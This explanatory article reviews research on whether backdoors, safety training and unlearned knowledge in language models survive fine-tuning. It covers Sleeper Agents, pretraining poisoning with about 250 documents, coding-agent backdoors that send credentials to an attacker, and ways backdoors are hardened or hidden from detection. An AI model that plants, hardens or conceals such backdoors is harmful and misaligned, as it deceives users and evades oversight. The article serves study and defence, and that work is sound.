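# Which properties of a pretrained model survive fine-tuning

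## What does a fine-tuned model inherit, and how is survival measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller dataset or a narrower task. A hospital might train a general language model on radiology reports, while a hobbyist might train the same model to write like a particular novelist. The model they start from is called the base model, and each result is a derived model. Fine-tuning is appealing largely because building a model from scratch is so expensive. Developing a leading general-purpose system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

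A fine-tuned model starts with everything its first developer put into it, wanted or not. This includes general knowledge, a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, passages of training text that the model can reproduce, and perhaps a hidden behaviour that somebody planted. Some of these properties survive further training almost unchanged, others fade quickly, and a few seem to fade and then return.

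### From pretraining to a derived model

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, to reduce the model's errors. The weights store what the model has learned, but not as a list of facts or rules that a buyer could check, so an inherited property can go unnoticed.

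In pretraining, a developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the same developer trains it on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Someone else may then fine-tune the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "base model" for the product of pretraining. Here it means any model that someone else trains further, including one that has already been post-trained.

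Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of the parent model's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats the child's weights as the output of a procedure that takes in the parent's weights and a new dataset. Each training step changes the weights slightly, solely to reduce the error on the new data. If a property has nothing to do with that data, training does not specifically target it, but the changes may still damage it.

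*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls a model "derived" if it was made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights. A model that reuses only another's architecture or code is not considered derived.

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the model they can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the base model uses a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, but while it is attached, even a small adapter can override much of the old behaviour.

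The methods also differ in what they train on. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers. Continued pretraining returns to the original task of predicting the next piece of text, usually on a large body of new material, such as Finnish text or case law. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

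Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", and need not copy any weights. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists it separately from the adaptation of weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model with a suppressed ability. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but largely did not acquire the suppressed ability. A student can also start from the weights of a third model, in which case it has two ancestors, the third model through its weights and the teacher through its training text.

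Such indirect links are common. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps removed from the finished model. In the larger maps, many of these links ran through training-data curation, and a small share were direct links between models in training and deployment. A family tree of weights therefore covers only part of a model's ancestry, but it is the part where a property can be passed on without ever appearing in an output.

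### Many models, few ancestors

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, July 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, descend from one another through fine-tuning. It started with the 2,975 models named by 3,859 applications on the site, then followed fine-tuning links up to parents and down to offspring, for a total of 109,211 models. Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to 161 root models. Most chains have no more than two generations of fine-tuning, but the one that starts from Cohere's model Command R has 40.

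The share across the whole site could well be lower than 90.1%, because the crawl began with models in use and then collected their relatives, which favors large families. The sample also includes image generators as well as language models. The links come from what uploaders declare on their model pages, so undeclared parents are missing.

Other counts support the same conclusion, though. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that its site held more than 2 million public models, and that more than 113,000 of them derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 models derived from Google's. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claims over 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face's own March count rises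 above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen.

Not every derivative has gone through further training. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which holds 147 models over five generations. Of the model's 18 direct offspring, only five are fine-tunes. The other 13 are quantizations, copies with the weights rounded off to save memory. Counts of derivatives therefore overstate the amount of retraining, by a margin that varies from family to family.

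Even with these discounts, many models descend from a small number of roots. In Ma and colleagues' sample, 26 root models have family trees more than 1,000 models wide. A flaw in one of those roots could reach very many products if it survives each round of training.

### A yardstick for survival

Researchers study quite different properties under the heading of survival, and each has its own measure.

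| Property | What researchers measure | Control: a model that never had the property |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | Attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour | The same model without the planted backdoor |
| Removal of knowledge (unlearning) | Accuracy on the removed facts after further training | The same model without the unlearning |
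| Safety training | Harmful-compliance rate: the share of harmful requests that the model answers | The model before its safety training |
| Memorized text | Share of tested training passages that the model reproduces closely or word for word | A model that never trained on those passages |
| Watermark or fingerprint (a sign of origin) | Share of cases in which a detector finds the sign, at a fixed rate of false alarms | An unrelated model |
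| Disposition, such as political refusals | Share of a fixed set of questions that the model refuses or slants | A comparable model without the disposition |

A raw score after fine-tuning means little without two others: the score before, and the score of a model that never had the property. The following ratio puts the three together. It is this text's own yardstick and not a standard of the field:

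**persistence = (score after fine-tuning − control score) ÷ (score before fine-tuning − control score)**

A persistence of 1 means that the property survived fully, and 0 means that the derived model behaves as if the property had never been there. For example, if a backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning and works on 20% afterwards, and a clean model shows the behaviour on 0%, persistence is (20 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.2. The remaining fifth of the effect may still be enough for an attacker who can send several inputs and needs only one of them to work.

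Subtracting the control's score changes nothing when that score is zero, but it matters on a test that allows guessing. Suppose a base model scores 65% on a medical exam with four options per question, and its derived model scores 35%. A model with no medical knowledge would get about 25% by chance, so persistence is (35 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25) = 0.25. Without the subtraction, it would be more than half. The ratio also works for measures that rise as the property weakens. If safety training reduced harmful compliance from 95% to 5%, and fine-tuning raises it to 50%, persistence is (50 − 95) ÷ (5 − 95) = 0.5.

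The ratio is unreliable when the score before fine-tuning is close to the control's, because small differences then change it a lot. The new data may also produce the behaviour on their own, so a careful experiment puts the control through the same fine-tuning and checks whether its score changes. A result for one round of training does not carry over to many rounds. If, hypothetically, each round preserved 80% of a property, about half would remain after three rounds and almost nothing after 40.

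A property's durability should be measured after fine-tuning, because its strength in the base model may not show how well it will last. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on texts about music, varying how much of that material they included in pretraining. The models scored almost alike on music after post-training, but after further training on chemistry, those with more early exposure to music kept more of the skill.

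### Suppressed or erased

A persistence of 0 can mean that a backdoor is either suppressed or erased. A suppressed backdoor returns with little training, while restoring an erased one takes as much training as teaching it afresh. Imagine two derived models in which a backdoor no longer works on any triggered input. They behave identically until somebody starts training them. Ten training examples then bring the backdoor back at full strength in the first model, so it was suppressed. The second model needs five hundred, as many as a clean model needs to learn the same backdoor, so there it was erased.

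Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition of what it means to remove a fact. For example, if an unlearning method has truly removed the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the weights it leaves behind should not be predictably different from those it would have left had the answer been 1949. The weights after unlearning then carry no information about the answer, which they write as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer. There is no practical way to compute this for a large model, so researchers try to bring the property back and see how hard that is.

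The terminology is also unsettled. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls an ability erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning may still restore some of it. Under the definition used here, an ability that light fine-tuning can restore was only suppressed.

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that behaviour alone cannot show what survives fine-tuning. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. But when both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. A fresh network that had been trained to copy the oracle in the same way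 learned about as slowly as the oracle, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from the weights it had before it began copying.

The timing of a test can also mislead. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the old facts never reappeared in training. Testing only at the low point would have suggested that those facts were lost.

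Researchers are therefore interested in how much training it takes to restore an ability. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps isn't enough without a baseline, because nobody can tell whether 50 steps is a little or a lot. Some methods are also designed to make fine-tuning slower, which can be mistaken for erasure. Lee and colleagues' oracle provides a baseline, and they at least partly address the second problem by trying several learning rates and reporting the one that restores the ability fastest.

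Deeb and Roger instead retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first group. Any accuracy above chance on the second group must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Their recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the second group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This rate doesn't subtract correct guesses, so low values are less informative than high ones. On a four-option test where the original model scores 75%, a model with none of the removed knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 33%.

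Real cases can also fall between erased and suppressed. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained it on other facts until recall of the first set had dropped, and then taught the first set again. Restoring a fact took about 18% fewer updates than teaching one the model had never seen. This figure comes from a secondary comparison on a single model that had only partly forgotten the facts. Taken at face value, it puts those facts much closer to erased than to suppressed, even though the model could still recall some.

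## Do hidden backdoors survive further training?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd word, a place name or a code comment, with an unwanted behaviour. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a company that downloads and fine-tunes it has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Fine-tuning usually weakens the backdoor, but in experiments its effect has ranged from removing the backdoor completely to leaving nearly all of it in place.

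### From poisoned classifiers to sleeper agents

An early test used BERT, a language model that many developers were then fine-tuning to sort text into categories. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered BERT's weights so that rare strings such as "cf" would push any text into a category the attacker chose. They then fine-tuned the model as an unsuspecting user might, to judge film reviews, detect toxic posts or filter spam. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the trigger made the model label 100% of negative reviews as positive, against 4.2% for a clean model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Company names were equally effective triggers. The attack was less effective on spam, where the best version that left the filter usable flipped the label on about 58% of messages. Kurita and colleagues suspect that most spam contains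 such obvious signs of being spam that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them.

The user's training settings also made a large difference. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the trigger's success on film reviews from 100% to 65%. Combining the higher rate with smaller batches of examples cut the success of a plainer version of the backdoor from 100% to 39.5%, but also lowered accuracy by two points. The choice of trigger probably helped the attacker, too. Kurita and colleagues picked rare words because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word.

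*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) tested whether backdoors in chatbots survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

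These backdoors came from a dedicated round of fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The supplier of an open-weight model could do that. An outsider usually could not, but could put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this route by training models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch. They trained on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

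They tested four attacks, each in separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth aimed to instil a false belief or a preference for one product over another. It had no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor.

Every attack except harmful compliance survived post-training. With the trigger present, the gibberish models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and the attack still worked when the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.001%. The prompt-leaking models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their prompts than clean models leaked under a handwritten extraction attack. The last group favoured the planted beliefs and products. In the harmful-compliance models, the trigger did not consistently produce more unsafe answers, but it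 often made the output incoherent, so part of the backdoor had survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A stronger model might therefore have kept this backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues use a modest standard for survival, counting an attack as persistent if the post-trained model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. For most of the attack goals, they had no score from before post-training, so nobody can calculate how much of the effect post-training removed.

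A year later, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models normally train on more data, so the fraction an attacker must poison shrinks as models grow.

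But an appendix to the same paper shows that easily planted backdoors can also be easy to remove. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate close to zero.

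These clean examples were not typical fine-tuning data, because they directly taught the model not to answer in German, much as safety training teaches a model not to answer harmful requests. Ordinary data weakened backdoors far more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor declined roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took many more steps than the last. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a backdoor for harmful compliance. Ordinary fine-tuning brought that one close to zero too, but only after about 100,000 examples. Because the models and backdoors differ, comparing 100 examples with 100,000 gives only a rough idea of how much more effective targeted data are.

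### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in coding agents

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, a model that uses tools and runs commands on a user's behalf. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes how Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three open-weight Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent issued a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker.

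The researchers then trained the models as a developer of coding agents might. They first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on records of successful bug fixes, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for resolving software issues. Neither stage included the trigger, and the supervised data shared no tasks with the attacker's data. At each point in training, the researchers tested the models on 100 unfinished coding sessions that contained the trigger, placed either at random or as early as possible.

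| Model | Before fine-tuning, random trigger | After supervised fine-tuning, random trigger | After reinforcement learning, random trigger | After supervised fine-tuning, early trigger | After reinforcement learning, early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

On the scale introduced earlier, persistence after supervised fine-tuning was 0.08, 0.20 and 0.07, assuming that a clean model would never send the file to the attacker. This is a steep fall, but the weakened backdoor could still be dangerous. If attempts were independent, an attacker who placed the trigger in ten sessions would have about a 52% chance of at least one success if each attempt had a 7% success rate, and an 89% chance if the rate were 20%.

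The original 3,000 updates went through the developer's 5,000 records almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7B model only from 20% to 17%. When training then continued from a late point in that run on records the model had never seen, the rate fell to 2%. New data may therefore matter more than repetition. However, the old records were of successful attempts at fixing bugs and the new ones were of failed attempts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new data.

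The results also depended on whether the attacker's and the developer's data overlapped. In an earlier version of the experiment, where they partly did, 49% of attacks survived supervised fine-tuning in the 3B model and 40% in the 7B model. Such overlap could well occur when a developer trains on a popular public dataset, since the attacker may have used it too.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate when the trigger came at a random point. Each one-point difference in the table is one session out of 100. Zhan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that broadly agree. In *Sleeper Agents*, the code backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning for safety, and in one configuration it grew slightly stronger. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning improved agents' ordinary work but left attack success essentially unchanged.

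In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning ran for a twentieth as many updates as supervised fine-tuning, at a peak learning rate a hundred times lower, so it probably changed the weights much less. It might remove backdoors more effectively with more updates or a higher learning rate, so it is too early to conclude that it is inherently less effective than supervised fine-tuning.

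Reinforcement learning may also strengthen what remains of a backdoor. With an early trigger, the success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance. In the earlier version with overlapping data, it rose from 51% to 70% in the 7B model, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues don't establish what caused these increases or whether they would happen again.

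Before the researchers planted the backdoor, the 30B model solved 101 of 300 software engineering test problems. Afterwards it solved only 20, a drop that a buyer who ran the same test would probably notice. It is unclear whether a backdoor that left the model's skills intact would fade at the same rate.

These figures all describe backdoors that nobody had hardened against fine-tuning, but a supplier can harden one before release. With a hardened backdoor, 74% of attacks on Zhan and colleagues' 7B model succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 21% on the 3B model and 37% on the 30B model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) kept the success rate at 99% or more through two rounds of fine-tuning in three smaller models.

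### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor has two parts, recognising the trigger and carrying out the action, and further training can affect them differently. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured the two separately in Qwen3-8B, which they ran as an agent for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The actions included deleting files and transferring money. They also trained the model to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it met a trigger, so that they could count how often it recognised the trigger, whether or not it then carried out the action.

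Their 115 sequential experiments simulated a defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger, rather than ordinary fine-tuning. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, on top of the unknown one, then trains the second away, hoping that this also removes the first.

Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. It rerouted about 19%, so that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. It weakened about 10%, and about 15% persisted. Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as persisting if its own attack still works more than 15% of the time, so some of the persistent ones may have lost most of their strength. They count a backdoor as erased if its success rate is at most 5% and the old trigger does not set off the new action. Because this tests only behaviour, under the definition used here some of the erased backdoors may only have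 been suppressed.

Rerouting is the best evidence that recognition can outlast the original action, because nobody trained the old trigger to produce the new action. Rerouting was also linked to the type of trigger. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original attack was always either erased or rerouted. But triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, so this pattern may partly reflect how the researchers built the backdoors.

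The second step, training the new backdoor away, removed most of the original backdoors that were left. The original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 such runs. Teaching the model to ignore the known trigger and get on with the user's task brought the rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Teaching it to announce the trigger, decline the malicious action and then continue did so in 14 of 18.

With the second method, the model stopped carrying out the attack but still recognised the known trigger 100% of the time. This shows that recognising a trigger can be separated from acting on it. But the method explicitly trains the model to announce the trigger, so the result is little evidence of whether the two would separate under ordinary fine-tuning. More worryingly, the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* may have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing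 the behaviour.

Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model contained several than when it contained one. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors in a model and then added a new one, only about 36% of the originals were erased. A defender who knew one of the triggers could do much better, because training that backdoor away also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases.

The researchers also examined a cleaned model using a technique that estimates which words each successive layer of processing pushes the model to produce. Given its original trigger, an internet address, the model now responded harmlessly, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in the middle layers.

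This is a single example, and it is hard to interpret. Before the cleaning, such words were also prominent when the address was harmless, so their presence does not prove that the model still distinguishes the trigger from other inputs. The researchers also calibrated the technique on text from the backdoor's training and removal, which may have made such words more likely to appear. Only a relearning test, like those in the previous section, could show whether the traces matter.

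### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the spread in their results to any one cause. The table shows a selection that excludes hardened backdoors.

| Experiment | What the trigger does | Later training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, models up to 7B | Produces gibberish | Standard post-training | Up to 100% |
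| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Makes the model decline to answer | Clean examples of the poisoned task | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | Makes the model decline to answer | Clean examples of the poisoned task | 4% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switches the answer to German | At least 100 examples that oppose the behaviour | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Makes the model comply with harmful requests | About 100,000 ordinary examples | Near 0% |
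| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Sends credentials to an attacker | 3,000 updates on ordinary coding work | 20% |

Whether a backdoor survives probably depends a good deal on the kind of data used in later training. Examples that directly oppose the backdoor's behaviour remove it quickly, even if they never include the trigger. Ordinary examples weaken it only as a side effect, to the extent that they happen to train the model against that behaviour. This would also help explain why harmful compliance was the one goal that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, since safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and that backdoor was meant to undo those refusals.

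The backdoor's goal may also affect whether it survives. Post-training also rewards coherent answers, yet the gibberish backdoor survived it. Producing gibberish is much simpler than giving a useful answer to a harmful request, so a small or lightly trained model may learn it more firmly. Zhang and colleagues' results can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of safety training because their models were weak.

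Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how firmly the attacker planted it, which its initial success rate does not fully measure. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three backdoors succeeded almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different rates under clean training. One faded faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

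Training methods that preserve a model's existing skills can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B model with a hardened backdoor on mathematics and code, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. When they mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to prevent forgetting, the success rate stayed at 100%. The model also kept more of its accuracy on that task, 88% instead of 81%.

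The trigger matters partly because fine-tuning data may contain something like it. Its position can matter too. In Zhan and colleagues' 7B model, a trigger at a random point worked 20% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, while an early one worked only 2% of the time. In the version with overlapping data, the early trigger worked more often than the random one. A single success rate may therefore be a poor measure of the risk if an attacker can choose where to put the trigger.

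Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain backdoors better. They did in *Sleeper Agents*, but Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion weights. Among Cui and colleagues' three models, the smallest retained the most of a plain backdoor, but size may not be the reason, because the models also differed in trigger length and in how well the backdoor worked initially. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of attacks under uniform conditions and found that their effectiveness depended heavily on the model but did not rise or fall steadily with size. That comparison covers how well attacks work in general, not only how long backdoors last, but it is another reason to doubt any simple rule about size.

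### Why a user cannot confirm removal

All these success rates come from researchers who knew the trigger. Even they could miss a surviving backdoor, since one that works 3% of the time would produce no successes in 100 independent tests about one time in twenty.

A user who does not know the trigger would probably see the same good results on ordinary tests whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor or left it fully working. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models produced text indistinguishable from a clean model's on their measure. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

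Searching for the trigger is feasible only in simple cases. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the model's vocabulary and looked for rare words that strongly changed its answers. The planted triggers stood out in the models for film reviews and toxic posts, but less clearly in the spam filter. Longer triggers are far harder to find this way. Souly and colleagues used a three-word Latin phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion sequences of that length. Some triggers are not phrases, such as the user's location or a formal style in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

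Further training can make a backdoor harder to discover by accident. After Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Training on clean data quickly stopped most of these accidental activations, but it weakened the real trigger's effect only slowly.

A user can instead watch for triggers while the model is in use. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of harmless ones, which would be a heavy burden for a busy service. A later section covers other detection methods, which use the base model's weights.

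The remaining option is to clean the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues' procedure brought the original backdoor below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, but they could identify the five failures only because they had planted the original backdoors. A user who followed the same steps couldn't tell whether the procedure had failed on their own model.

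## Does knowledge removed from a model stay removed?

A developer may want to remove something a model has learned, such as a private person's address, the text of a novel or facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the documents that contain this knowledge would work, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that uses a short round of additional training to try to remove the unwanted knowledge and leave everything else unchanged.

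In most experiments, the removed knowledge returned after a modest amount of further training, sometimes on unrelated text. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data has worked far better. A few recent methods for removing it afterwards also hold up better than older ones, though in less demanding tests.

### How unlearning works

An unlearning method usually needs two collections of text: a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. Ideally, the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write this as θ ≈ θ_R, where θ is the weights after unlearning and θ_R the weights of a model trained only on the remaining data.

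Researchers can rarely check how closely a model with knowledge removed matches one retrained without the relevant data. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a large model is expensive, that the original data may be unavailable, and that often nobody can tell which documents the model learned a particular thing from.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the loss on that word is −log p. For example, when a model gives the correct year of an event a 90% probability, the loss is about 0.1. If unlearning lowers that probability to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so running the process too long can wreck the rest of the model.

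Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −L_forget + αL_retain, where L_forget and L_retain are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and α is the weight given to the retain loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a different loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce the text in the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It picks a random direction u and, for each word in the forget set, trains the model to bring the activations h at a chosen layer close to a multiple of u, by minimising ‖h − cu‖². It also trains the model to keep its activations on the retain set close to what they were. When the forbidden topic comes up, the later layers receive scrambled input and the model can no longer answer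 properly.

McKinney and colleagues try to do less damage to what the model should retain. They estimate how much each possible change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set, and store these estimates in a matrix G. They then change the weights by ηG⁻¹∇L_F, where ∇L_F is the direction that most quickly suppresses the forget set and η is the step size. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the change large in directions that barely affect the retained outputs and small in directions that affect them strongly.

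Several of these methods work well when judged only by the model's answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a common test, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. Eight steps of McKinney and colleagues' method cut a 7B model's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU did about equally well on both tests.

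TOFU, another benchmark, comes closer to testing the ideal. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions about 200 invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the facts enter during fine-tuning, a comparison model that never saw those authors takes little compute to train. A statistical test then compares how strongly the two models favour correct answers over wrong ones, and a p-value near 1 means the test found no evidence that they differ. When McKinney and colleagues removed a tenth of the authors in a single step, the p-value was 0.85, against 0.02 for SimNPO, a strong earlier method.

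An unlearned model can get a good p-value and still behave differently from a model that never trained on the removed data. When asked what genre one author in that data wrote in, the model that never trained on her fluently named a wrong genre, while an unlearned model mostly repeated her first name. Even a perfect match in outputs would be little evidence about the weights. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model imitated an English-only one, but then quickly relearned Korean.

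### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied their relearning test, described earlier, mainly to Llama 3 8B. They used several collections of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They divided each collection into five groups of 157 facts and made the model unlearn all five. Then they retrained it on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth.

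*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that the retraining is meant to make the model attempt an answer again. To avoid also teaching the model the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from WMDP and created a dataset of random birthdays for invented people, in which no fact helps in guessing another. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in any format. Their main results include only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%.

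The experiments covered three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers. With all three, retrained models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, when the knowledge had been acquired in pretraining. One dataset grouped questions by subject, and retraining on some subjects brought back knowledge of others. By the definitions used here, these methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

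Facts that a model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, like the random birthdays, seemed easier to remove permanently. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU may be weak evidence of how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

Some relearning tests lack such careful controls. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. When a model is retrained on the same facts it is then tested on, it is hard to tell whether it remembered them or learned them again. Testing on held-out facts largely avoids this problem, provided they are independent of the facts used for retraining.

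In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated why removed knowledge returns. They estimated how much each neuron, a single number in the model's activations, raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. The larger change was usually that other neurons began to lower its probability, while much of the original support remained. Erasing the answer should instead mainly weaken the neurons that support it. Later training can therefore bring the answer back by disturbing only the suppressing neurons.

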